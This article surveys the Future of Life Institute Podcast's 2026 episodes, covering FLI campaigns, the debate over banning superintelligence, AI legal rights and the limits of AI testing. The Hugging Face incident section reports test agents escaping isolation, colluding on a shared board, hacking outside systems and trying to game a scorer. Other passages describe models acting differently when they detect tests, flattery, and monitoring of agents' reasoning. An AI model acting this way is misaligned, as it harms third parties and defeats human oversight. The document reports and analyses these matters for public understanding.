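# The Future of Life Institute Podcast in 2026

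## The podcast, its host and FLI's campaigns

The Future of Life Institute Podcast is a long-form interview show about the dangers and uses of powerful technology. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is a nonprofit that makes grants, educates the public and does advocacy within the United Nations, the US government and European Union institutions. FLI employs the show's host and describes the show as "part of a broader mission" that includes this advocacy.

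The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded in 2014. Its founders include Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre, now its chief executive. It became known for the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines from a 2017 conference, and later for a March 2023 open letter asking AI developers to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Its stated remit covers biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change as well as AI. The podcast once covered a similar range of subjects, including an episode with Ann Pace on storing and sequencing the genetic material of wild species to protect biodiversity, but every 2026 episode in the table below is about AI.

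### The Statement on Superintelligence and the campaigns after it

In October 2025 FLI published the Statement on Superintelligence ("the Statement"), and most of its public work since then builds on it. Superintelligence means AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and several leading companies openly aim to build it. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing it until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

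Both conditions have to hold at once, so neither agreement among scientists nor public support would be enough to lift the ban alone. The call is one sentence long. It sets no threshold for "broad" or "strong" and names no institution to decide when either has been reached. It also has no end date, unlike the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter.

The signatories agree on very little else in politics. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who did most to create modern neural networks; Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan.

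Four more projects followed in 2026: the Pro-Human AI Declaration, Protect What's Human, the Pro-Human Assembly 2026 and the Summer 2026 edition of the FLI AI Safety Index. In early December, the Future of Life Institute's home page carried the headline "Fighting for a human future" and listed all four together. FLI files the Declaration and Protect What's Human under communications, the Assembly under both communications and its futures programme, and the Index under policy and research.

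The Index assesses companies, while the other campaigns appeal to the public. FLI began the series in December 2024. In the earlier editions, a panel of outside experts gave letter grades to developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for their safety practices.

"Pro-human AI" is FLI's 2026 campaign term for AI that serves people under their control and does not replace them. It covers far more than the Statement does. A ban on superintelligence would not affect a chatbot that a lonely teenager treats as a best friend, or software that does an office worker's job, but someone who wants pro-human AI may object to either. The wider term gives FLI common cause with people who worry mainly about children, family life or work, and several of them were guests on the podcast during the year.

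### Gus Docker and the format

Gus Docker hosts and directs the show. According to his Future of Life Institute staff biography, *Gus Docker*, he studied philosophy and computer science at the University of Copenhagen and takes part in the work of Effective Altruism Denmark. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out, by evidence and argument, where money and effort do the most good, and many people who work on AI risk came to the subject through it. As a guest on the Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Podcast*, Docker said he was excited about the long-term future despite the risks from AI, and compared the technological distance between now and the far future to that between the Stone Age and today.

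In a normal episode, Docker talks with one guest. The episode opens with about a minute of preview, followed by about eight to twelve chapters, which FLI lists with time stamps in the show notes. FLI's own feed offers each episode as a YouTube video and in an audio player, and the show is also on Apple Podcasts and Spotify.

Episodes have become slightly longer. The directory Play Podcasts lists a median length of 1 hour 5 minutes for the whole catalogue since 2015. The median for the twenty 2026 episodes with a published running time is about 1 hour 14 minutes. The shortest of these, with Connor Leahy, is 49 minutes.

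On the podcast's website, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) promises a conversation "each week", while Play Podcasts calls the schedule fortnightly. Over 2026 as a whole, the actual rate was between weekly and fortnightly. From 7 January to 12 June, a new episode appeared every eleven days on average. The pace rose in the autumn, with six episodes between 25 September and 27 October, or slightly more than one a week. The year's total was still well below that of 2019, the show's busiest year, when FLI released 55 episodes.

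### The episodes of 2026

The podcast released about thirty episodes in 2026, judging by two directories. Play Podcasts listed 269 episodes on 12 June, fifteen of them from 2026, and by early December radio.at listed 284, or fifteen more. The total could be off by one or two because the directories may count differently. Twenty-five of the episodes are in the table. The other five or so came out between mid-June and late September, a period for which only David Manheim's episode of 17 July has a firm title and date.

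| Date | Guest | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January | Nora Ammann, Advanced Research and Invention Agency (UK) | Avoiding both rogue AI and runaway competition |
| 20 January | Oly Sourbut, Future of Life Foundation | AI tools that strengthen human reasoning |
| 27 January | Deric Cheng, Windfall Trust | Work, tax and welfare in an AI economy |
| 6 February | Ryan Kidd, MATS | AI safety research and careers in it |
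| 20 February | Andrea Miotti, ControlAI | A global ban on superintelligence |
| 5 March | Zak Stein, researcher on child development and education | AI and the human need for attachment |
| 16 March | Emilia Javorsky, FLI | "AI vs Cancer", an essay read aloud |
| 20 March | Emilia Javorsky, FLI | What AI can and cannot do about cancer |
| 2 April | Li-Lian Ang, BlueDot Impact | Layered defences against AI risks |
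| 17 April | Carina Prunkl, Inria | Why tests of AI systems lag behind the systems |
| 29 April | Peter Wildeford, AI Policy Network | Forecasting AI progress |
| 7 May | Charlie Bullock, Institute for Law and AI | Preparing governments without fixing rules too early |
| 11 May | Anthony Aguirre, FLI | Building AI tools instead of AI replacements |
| 26 May | Michael Toscano, Institute for Family Studies | Chatbots as rivals to the family |
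| 12 June | Claire Boine, European University Institute | Addictive design in AI companions |
| 17 July | David Manheim, AI Evaluation Consensus | Making tests of AI systems more reliable |
| 25 September | Katrina Manson, journalist | Human control over AI-assisted military targeting |
| 29 September | Tom Cozens | A short film about the AI race |
| 6 October | Michael Patrick Clarkson | A film about social erasure by AI |
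| 13 October | Garrison Lovely, journalist | The commercial race to replace people |
| 22 October | Sherry Turkle, MIT | Emotional attachment to chatbots |
| 27 October | Meia Chita-Tegmark, FLI | How AI is changing human psychology |
| 13 November | Max Tegmark, FLI and MIT | Rogue AI swarms and loss of control |
| 25 November | Connor Leahy, AI researcher and campaigner | A security incident at Hugging Face, and AI swarms |
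| 2 December | Anthony Aguirre, FLI | The case against legal rights for AI |

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions itself, and a swarm is a large group of agents working together. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. AI companions are chatbots that people use as friends, partners or confidants.

Two of the twenty-five episodes are not interviews by Docker. Ryan Kidd's is a cross-post from *The Cognitive Revolution*, another AI podcast, whose host, Nathan Labenz, interviews him. Kidd helps run MATS, a programme that trains researchers in AI safety. Docker had already borrowed Labenz's episodes with Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI and with Nicholas Carlini, then a security researcher at Google DeepMind. The other exception is "AI vs Cancer", a recording of Javorsky's essay on the promise that AI will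 cure the disease. It lasts 2 hours 43 minutes, nearly an hour longer than any of the year's conversations with a published length. Javorsky appeared as a guest four days later to discuss it.

### Who the guests were

Twenty-three people account for the twenty-five episodes, because Aguirre and Javorsky each have two.

| Type of guest | Guests | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| FLI leaders and staff | 4 | 6 |
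| Policy researchers | 5 | 5 |
| Researchers and staff at other nonprofits and public agencies | 5 | 5 |
| Academics | 3 | 3 |
| Other campaigners | 2 | 2 |
| Journalists | 2 | 2 |
| Guests discussing films | 2 | 2 |
| Employees of leading AI companies | 0 | 0 |
| Open opponents of FLI's aims | 0 | 0 |

Some of these classifications are judgement calls. Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark are academics as well as founders of FLI, and they count here as FLI. The five policy researchers are Bullock, Cheng, Manheim, Toscano and Wildeford, but Wildeford's AI Policy Network exists to influence legislation and Toscano's institute argues for a particular view of family life. Counting those two as campaigners instead would double the number of campaigners. Sourbut works for the Future of Life Foundation, a sister organisation of FLI, so a count that combined the two organisations would include five of the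 twenty-three guests.

FLI's own people were most prominent at the end of the year. They had three of the first fifteen episodes, including Javorsky's two on cancer, and three of the last four. Leahy was the only outsider to appear after Sherry Turkle, and during those weeks the show was largely a platform for FLI's founders.

In late September and early October, the podcast had a run of guests from outside research and policy. Manson, a journalist who covers military technology, appeared on *Can Humans Still Control AI-Assisted Kill Chains?* A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Two episodes about films followed, *Visualizing Moloch* and *Delisted*. Moloch is an online nickname for competition in which everyone acts sensibly for themselves and everyone ends up worse off. The run ended on 13 October with Garrison Lovely's *The Trillion-Dollar AI Race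 to Replace Us*.

The two zeros in the table need some explanation. Leahy comes closest to being an exception to the first, because he co-founded Conjecture, a small AI company in London, but one chapter of his episode is about how to ban superintelligence by law. Docker's last two guests of 2025, Steven Adler and David Duvenaud, had each worked at one of the largest AI developers. Adler was a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Duvenaud, a University of Toronto professor, led a team at Anthropic during a sabbatical. As for opponents, nobody on the list came on to argue that companies should press ahead to superintelligence or that the talk of catastrophe is exaggerated. In 2025, though, Docker interviewed Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI.

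The guest list does not record whom Docker invited or who declined, and company employees often need permission to give interviews. The missing summer episodes might include an exception or two, but twenty-five of about thirty episodes are accounted for, so the show did not regularly feature FLI's critics. Its guests do disagree, sometimes about important questions such as whether to write strict rules now or wait, but most of them already think AI needs more control than it has.

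### How far the show promotes the campaigns

FLI's campaign language features in Docker's podcast more than the campaigns themselves do, most notably in two episodes. Aguirre's May interview was mainly about the essay series "A Better Path for AI". FLI's chapter list for it includes "Pro-human tool AI" and "Defining pro-human AI", which together take up about twenty of the episode's ninety-six minutes. Tegmark's November interview ends with a chapter of about fourteen minutes called "The pro-human movement", and the episode description mentions that movement's push for enforceable safety standards.

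The show notes for the eleven episodes from January to April, and for the five from Turkle's to Aguirre's in December, contain no direct link to the Declaration, Protect What's Human, the Assembly or the Index. Even the notes for Tegmark's episode link only to a profile page on FLI's site. The notes do link to two pieces by guests from FLI, Javorsky's cancer essay in March and Aguirre's *The Rights Monster* in December.

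The plainest call to action in any of these notes comes from another organisation, ControlAI. FLI's notes for Miotti's February episode, on the case for a global ban, link to ControlAI's action page, its tools for contacting lawmakers and its job openings.

FLI does more of its promotion on its website. Its episode pages have a menu that lists the four projects under "Recent projects", and a sign-up box for a newsletter that FLI says has more than 70,000 subscribers. The menu also appears on the pages of old episodes, so the 2026 campaigns are now at the top of the page for *What Happens When Insiders Sound the Alarm on AI?* (2025), an interview with Karl Koch about whistleblowers. Someone who listens only in a podcast app could follow the show all year and hear a good deal about pro-human AI without coming across a link to the Declaration.

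## The case for banning superintelligence, and the objections

On 20 February, Andrea Miotti, founder of the nonprofit ControlAI, made the year's most direct case for prohibition. He wants a global ban on AI systems that can "outsmart and overpower humans", according to FLI's show notes for *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*. The notes only outline the conversation, but Miotti explains his reasoning at length in *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan that he wrote with three co-authors and discussed with Docker in an earlier episode.

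### Miotti's argument

Developers train AI systems instead of writing them line by line, and they cannot reliably predict what a new system will be able to do until they have built it. Yet several companies are trying to build one that outperforms people at everything. If that system's goals conflicted with human ones, people would lose and might not survive. Its operators could not rely on switching it off, because a system that plans better than they do could anticipate the attempt. Governments therefore have to act before such a system exists. Miotti also discussed the failure of kill switches in Peter McCormack's interview *The War Against AI Has Begun*.

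The step from conflicting goals to extinction is the weakest in the argument. Someone can accept that superintelligence would be hard to control and still doubt that it would kill everyone. But the case for a ban does not depend on certainty about extinction, since even a modest chance of an irreversible disaster would justify a good deal of caution.

Miotti does not expect the companies to stop on their own, and the episode covers their lobbying and a comparison with tobacco regulation. Tobacco companies spent decades funding doubt about the link between smoking and cancer while they lobbied against rules. The comparison fits the lobbying better than the ban Miotti proposes. Governments mostly taxed and restricted cigarettes instead of banning them, and acted after smoking had killed millions of people. Miotti is asking for a ban before the harm has happened, which is much harder to get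 through a legislature.

*A Narrow Path* would ban superintelligence, AI that can break out of its computing environment, and AI whose abilities its developers cannot bound in advance. Miotti and his co-authors want these measures to make superintelligence impossible to build for twenty years, while countries agree on a treaty and set up new international institutions. Narrow AI, built for a particular job, would stay legal.

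They would also prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems at machine speed. This would control recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same. Human researchers still limit how fast AI advances. Without that limit, a developer might go in a few months from a system it understands fairly well to one it does not understand at all, and neither testers nor governments could keep up. The line is hard to draw because engineers at AI companies already use AI to write code and run experiments.

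Miotti's political plan is to tell lawmakers and the public about the risk directly, because he thinks most of them have never heard the case. The plan has had some success in Britain. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians there had backed ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, though such rules would fall well short of a global ban.

### China, verification and the definition

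The most common objection is that if America paused and China did not, Americans could end up at the mercy of Chinese AI. JD Vance, the US vice president, suggested this in a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat.

Aguirre answers this in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, arguing that the first country to build a superintelligence would be the first to lose control of it, so no one could use it as a weapon. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also wants the US and China to stop the technology together. Jon Bateman asked him on the Carnegie Endowment's podcast whether a worldwide freeze was feasible.

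Aguirre's reply works only if both governments believe it. A government that expects to control its own superintelligence will see a ban as giving up a lead, and will suspect the other government of thinking the same way. Tom Cozens's episode of 29 September, *Visualizing Moloch*, is named after this trap.

Governments that agreed to a ban would still have to check on each other. Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, asked Aguirre how hard a global ban would be to implement. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes legal caps on the computing power a developer may use for training and running a model, with controls built into the chips. It helps that the most capable models need huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so a fixed cap allows more capable systems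 each year. Inspectors who count chips also cannot see whether the AI inside a permitted data centre is doing AI research.

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks the Statement is too vague to turn into policy. He debated a ban with Tegmark in November 2025 on the podcast *Doom Debates*. Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence, because governments could set safety standards, as they do for medicines, and leave companies to show that their systems meet them.

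This would improve on a one-sentence ban, but regulators would still have to decide which systems need a safety case and what counts as proof of control. The comparison with medicine also understates the danger of testing, because a drug in trials can hurt only the people who take it, while a very capable AI system might harm people outside the test.

### The cures a ban might delay

A ban could also lead to deaths, if superintelligence would have cured diseases. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Cancer kills nearly ten million people a year, so even a much smaller speed-up would matter.

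Emilia Javorsky, a physician-scientist who directs FLI's futures programme, gave the institute's answer in March. According to FLI's summary, she thinks biology's complexity, the quality of data and people's incentives limit cures more than a lack of intelligence does.

Complexity is the most familiar of these. Cancer is hundreds of diseases, and one tumour can contain cells with many different mutations. A drug may kill most of the cells and leave the resistant ones to grow back.

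Javorsky's point about data takes up about half an hour of the recorded essay, in the chapter "AI Solutions Derive from First Principles or Data". In mathematics, an AI system can reason from axioms and check its own proofs. Nobody understands the human body well enough to calculate what a new drug will do to a patient, so an AI system has to learn from measurements. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold could learn to predict protein shapes because laboratories had spent about fifty years collecting known structures. There is no collection of similar quality on how tumours respond to treatment.

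Companies have little reason to pay for trials of drugs they cannot patent, and hospitals gain little by sharing their records. A more intelligent AI system would not change these incentives. Javorsky still sees a role for AI in drug discovery, clinical trials and cutting medical bureaucracy.

The trial evidence so far mostly supports her. In January 2026 *The Lancet* published the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial in which more than 100,000 women had either AI-supported or ordinary breast screening. Radiologists using AI found more cancers at screening and had 44% fewer scans to read. Cancers that appeared between screenings fell from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women, a difference that could be due to chance. The software was a narrow tool trained on many labelled scans, so a ban on superintelligence would not remove this benefit.

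Drug development looks slower. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for treating a lung-scarring disease and to design a drug, rentosertib, that acts on that target. The drug improved patients' breathing in a trial published in 2025, but the trial had only 71 patients, and the company still needed to run larger ones. AI shortened the design stage but not the slow stage of testing on people.

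None of this disproves Amodei's prediction. His essay discusses slow experiments, missing data and regulation, and he still expects about a tenfold speed-up because very capable AI could invent better instruments and design better trials. We cannot tell from current tools whether he is right. Javorsky has good evidence that much of the medical benefit does not depend on superintelligence, so a ban would sacrifice less of it, but she has not shown that a ban would sacrifice none.

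### The Hugging Face incident

By the autumn, FLI's guests could discuss a real loss of control. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research network. The two main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. Greenblatt (2026) summarises the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

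OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack on 898 tasks. It meant the agents to work separately, without internet access. They got around both restrictions and set up a shared message board, where they swapped discoveries and divided up the work. Greenblatt reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI research model.

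The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to cheat on the tasks by learning how the automatic scorer worked and then tricking it. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group. Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the answers without solving the problems, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would reject those answers. According to OpenAI, its version of the scorer did not make the check that worried them, so the effort gained them nothing.

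Some agents refused to take part in the hacking. One called it "clearly unethical" and stayed out. Another stopped because it had no authorisation to attack an outside company, but resumed when a fellow agent posted a go-ahead.

OpenAI was slow to notice. An internal team saw signs of the message activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know what it meant. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

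OpenAI now calls the incident a "warning shot" and gives two reasons to think ordinary precautions would have helped. First, the tests ran without the protections that customers' versions have, and in later experiments one set of those protections made attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less likely. Second, OpenAI did not run its existing system for monitoring agents' written reasoning on these tests. It says this system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

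The two accounts of the agents' behaviour match, and METR and Redwood could check that behaviour against about 1,300 transcripts. Neither group examined the safeguards, so OpenAI is the only source for the two reassuring findings.

### What Tegmark and Leahy make of it

Max Tegmark's episode of 13 November opens with ten minutes on what the Future of Life Institute (FLI) calls the "Rogue bot swarms incident". FLI does not specify in its notes which incident this was, but the Hugging Face incident is the obvious candidate. Tegmark also discussed OpenAI's rogue agents on Democracy Now!, and Connor Leahy's episode of 25 November has Hugging Face in the title.

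Both episodes then cover AI's recent successes in mathematics and the prospect of recursive self-improvement. Together, these topics form an argument that agents can already escape their controls, their abilities are growing fast, and AI may soon speed up its own development. Tegmark spends about eighteen minutes on the incentives for self-improvement. A company that automates its research can pull ahead of its rivals, so each company has a reason to automate even if all would be safer waiting.

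The incident supports the first part of the argument well. OpenAI's agents acted together in ways nobody had asked for, and OpenAI found that some had stopped working on their own tasks and were gathering access and passwords for the group. Researchers have long predicted that AI systems would seek resources and access because these help with almost any goal, and some of these agents did so when the goal was only a test score.

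It is weaker evidence for extinction. Greenblatt found that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and that they often got in each other's way. A superintelligence might have none of these limitations, but that is a prediction about a different kind of system. In the meantime, better monitoring and isolation would address most of the failures OpenAI describes.

The mathematical results also need careful interpretation. AI systems settled several famous open problems in 2026, which shows that they can produce original work at the highest level. But proofs are easy to check. Some AI research is too, such as testing whether a program runs faster, but large experiments take time and expensive chips.

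If, as Javorsky argues, complexity and poor data would hold back a superintelligent cancer researcher, they might also hold back a superintelligence that was trying to take over. Her FLI colleagues could fairly answer that hacking and AI research take place on computers, where an agent can try something and see the result in seconds. The agents needed only a few days to get into Hugging Face. Still, the more a disaster depends on factories, laboratories or armies, the more the limits Javorsky describes would apply.

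Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher, rejects this framing altogether. He was the guest on Tech Won't Save Us' *Don't Fear the "Rogue" AI* (2026), released the day after Leahy's episode. The host, Paris Marx, blames such incidents on the companies' "poor systems management", and the two discuss how stories about all-powerful AI get in the way of dealing with the harm AI does now. OpenAI's failure to run its own monitoring fits Marx's explanation. But bad management and dangerous agents could both have contributed, and competent management matters more as the agents get better at hacking.

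Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, responded by asking OpenAI to release the details of the hack and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. He did not ask for a ban. Democracy Now! also quoted an open letter saying that society "may need the option to buy time". This is closer to Miotti's position, though having that option would not commit anyone to using it.

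The incident does support Miotti on one point. The model that did most of the damage was an internal one being tested, so a law that applied only when a company released a product would not have applied. Tegmark's comparison with medicines has the same gap unless the safety standards also cover training and testing.

### Aguirre's "rights monster"

Anthony Aguirre's episode of 2 December is about people giving away control of AI by law, whereas the danger discussed so far has been AI escaping that control. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) gives the full argument, which he developed with the neuroscientist Erik Hoel. The title echoes the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that enjoys everything so much that a strict utilitarian would have to give it all of society's resources.

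Hoel and Aguirre distinguish two reasons for treating something as a legal person. A human being is a natural person, with rights that nobody grants or may take away, while a company is a juristic person, with rights that the law grants because they are useful.

They argue that AI does not qualify as a natural person, because a natural person must be conscious, and specifically must be one lasting subject who can suffer or be happy. They think today's neural networks are probably not conscious. Even if the networks were, it would be unclear who the subject was, since a developer can run one model as thousands of simultaneous copies.

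They oppose juristic personhood because it could give AI systems power. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, gives the extreme example: if AI systems could vote, their copies would soon outnumber human voters. Almost nobody proposes that, but company rights are a more realistic route to power. According to the paper, Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent would run alone. American companies can already own property and spend money to influence elections, so the agent would in effect gain those powers too, and could use them to press for more.

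Hoel and Aguirre want the law to keep every AI system under the control of a natural person. They would require registration and decisions that a court can read, so that nobody could use an AI system to avoid liability. They also want developers to choose designs with as little capacity for consciousness as possible.

The strongest reply is Alexander and Simon's *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), which came out a month before the paper and names Tegmark among those it argues against. They argue that even full natural personhood would not stop people from switching off a dangerous system, because no right is absolute and courts routinely weigh rights against each other. They say that if the operator saved the system's state, a shutdown would be closer to detention than to execution. They add that a system with legal protection would have less reason to resist being shut down.

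Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a related case for much narrower rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that under present law, humans and advanced AI systems would each do best by disabling the other first, but that both would have a reason to keep the peace if AI systems had the kind of basic private-law rights companies have.

Alexander and Simon have a good answer to the claim that rights would forbid an off-switch, but a weaker one to the problem of copying. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began expecting staff to pause the relevant activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a severe alert. The law could allow an emergency suspension with a hearing afterwards, but holding hearings for 1,200 agents would be harder. An off-switch also wouldn't address an AI-run company that obeys every law while it buys property and political influence.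 Salib and Goldstein's proposal is more vulnerable to this objection because it would allow AI to own property. They would need to limit how much a large group of copies could own.

The two sides are closer on what to build. Alexander and Simon do not want rights for current systems, and they describe a ban on building AI that might deserve rights as a possible "plan A", with their own proposal as plan B. Aguirre also wants developers to avoid morally ambiguous systems. In *Debatable AI Persons*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives a reason to avoid such systems. If people cannot tell whether a system deserves rights, they may sacrifice human lives for something with no interests, or do terrible wrong to something that has interests. Aguirre's preferred solution is to build AI that is very unlikely to be conscious, but developers would need to know which designs those are, and scientists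 do not yet agree on what makes anything conscious.

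## Testing, forecasting and governing AI under uncertainty

Miotti's case for a ban rests on a prediction about what superintelligence would do. Several of Docker's other guests worked on how to act when nobody can predict what the next AI system will be able to do. Developers cannot work this out from a model's design, so they and governments rely on forecasts and evaluations (tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves), both of which can mislead.

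### What tests miss

Carina Prunkl, a researcher at the French computing institute Inria, discussed the weaknesses of AI testing in the episode *Why AI Evaluation Science Can't Keep Up*, released on 17 April. The first and last chapters are about a report that FLI does not name in its notes, almost certainly the International AI Safety Report 2026. More than 100 experts produced that report under Yoshua Bengio, and Prunkl was one of its lead writers.

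The conversation starts with the puzzle of why AI systems solve very hard problems but fail at easy ones. By 2025 they had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yet Prunkl and the report's other writers found that leading systems could still miscount objects in a picture or fail to recover from a simple mistake in a long task.

Training explains part of this. A computer can automatically check a mathematical answer or run a piece of code, so a model can practise on huge numbers of such problems and get reliable feedback. Developers have no equally easy way to score good judgement in a messy office project. This makes test results hard to interpret. An employer can assume that a mathematician knows how to count, but can't assume that an AI model with a high score on a hard test can do easier tasks.

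Tests before release also miss how a system behaves once people use it, which the report calls an "evaluation gap". OpenAI ran into this in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Its standard tests and a trial with a small share of users had gone well. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. After the release, the model praised users' bad ideas and encouraged rash decisions, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

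Some effects of AI take months to appear. Prunkl and Docker spent about seven minutes on autonomy and de-skilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising. The best-known evidence of de-skilling from AI is a Polish study published in 2025. Doctors at four centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they started using AI, and in 22.4% of the ones they did without it afterwards. Other changes at the centres might account for some of the drop, but testing the software alone could not have detected it.

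### Manheim's four failures

In the 17 July episode, *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them*, Docker and David Manheim, head of methodology at the AI Evaluation Consensus project, discussed unclear reporting, training to the test, benchmark saturation and models that behave differently when they recognise a test. AI companies had supplied examples of all four before the episode came out.

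Unclear reporting can make a true number misleading. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, found that the version OpenAI released the following April solved about 10%. OpenAI had tested a different version and used more computing power.

Meta provided an example of tuning for the test in April 2025, when it entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. That version, which Meta had optimised for conversation, came second. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

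A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so highly that their scores no longer distinguish them. In 2020, GPT-3 scored 44% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. By 2024 the best models were scoring around 90%, and researchers who checked the questions estimated that 6.5% contained errors. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may partly mean that a model has learned the mistakes in the answer key.

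Better habits would fix much of this. Companies can publish which version they tested, how many attempts it had and how much computing power it used, while testers can keep questions secret and retire old benchmarks. A model that can detect that it is being tested is a much harder problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, sometimes said during tests that it thought it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, it misbehaved somewhat more often, so its good behaviour in ordinary tests was weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use than it had seemed.

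Manheim and Docker also discussed proxies, the easier measurements that testers use in place of what they want to know. They discussed them alongside biosecurity, where the gap between the two can be large. In 2025, o3 scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about laboratory problems, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. But advice on a failed experiment is only part of what a novice would need to make a dangerous virus. A trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without AI would be more informative, but it takes months, and companies may have released better models by the time it ends.

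The episode also covers real-world testing, which has its own dangers. An agent needs real tools to show what it can do, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents shortly before LawAI (2026) co-hosted a policy event on the subject in August. Testers need stronger isolation as their tests become more realistic, but strong isolation is one of the clues a model can use to recognize a test.

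### Forecasting, and whether AI is "normal"

If tests give a poor picture of today's AI systems, forecasts of later ones rest on unreliable data. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network and a highly ranked forecaster, discussed how to forecast despite this problem in the Future of Life Institute's *Why AI Is Not a Normal Technology* on 29 April. He spends eleven minutes on his method and also discusses benchmark trends, adoption lags and prediction markets.

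The best-known trend comes from METR, and Wildeford wrote about it on his blog in 2025. METR timed skilled people on software tasks, then estimated the task length at which an AI system's success rate fell to 50%. In March 2025 the best model's limit was about 50 minutes and had been doubling roughly every seven months. Extending that trend would have predicted about two hours by November 2025, but METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released that month, was 4 hours 49 minutes.

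The simple forecast was therefore too cautious, though perhaps by less than it seems. METR's margin of error for Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to more than twenty, because its tests had too few long tasks to measure the model precisely. Extrapolation gets the direction right, but this same saturation problem makes the measurements less reliable just as the forecasts start to matter more.

According to FLI's notes, Wildeford argued that AI is neither a bubble nor a normal technology. These are separate claims, because investors can overpay for a technology that still transforms the economy, as they did with British railways in the 1840s. A crash in AI shares would therefore be weak evidence about AI's eventual effects.

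The phrase "normal technology" comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, who published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They also apply it to technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They argue that AI will change society over decades, because a new method has to become a useful product, and people and organisations then have to change how they work. Factory owners needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control of AI during a similarly slow transition.

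In Conspicuous Cognition's *AI Sessions #1*, the philosopher Henry Shevlin and the show's host compared this view with its opposite, AI as a "superintelligent alien species". Someone can reject both views, and the chapters of Wildeford's episode suggest one reason to. The fifteen minutes right after the "normal technology" question cover the security implications of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software.

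Slow adoption offers little protection against hackers. A hospital may take years to reorganise its work around AI, but a criminal can use a new model to attack it the week the model is released. The hospital will still install patches at its usual slow pace. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that tools for finding flaws have tended to help defenders, who can repair their software before anyone attacks it. This works when defenders get the tool first and have the staff to use it. Their thesis seems more convincing about offices and factories than about security.

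Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Others can check this prediction, and if AI clearly outperformed people at either task, that would undermine the essay's claim that human intelligence is not what limits performance at these tasks. Wildeford ended by discussing when AI may surpass human forecasters, and Manheim covered both forecasting and persuasion.

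### Radical optionality

In the 7 May episode, *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), presented a proposal for governments that cannot tell which of these forecasts to believe. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), which he wrote with LawAI's director, Christoph Winter, sets out the proposal at length. Their colleague Mackenzie Arnold has also presented it in a talk for Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

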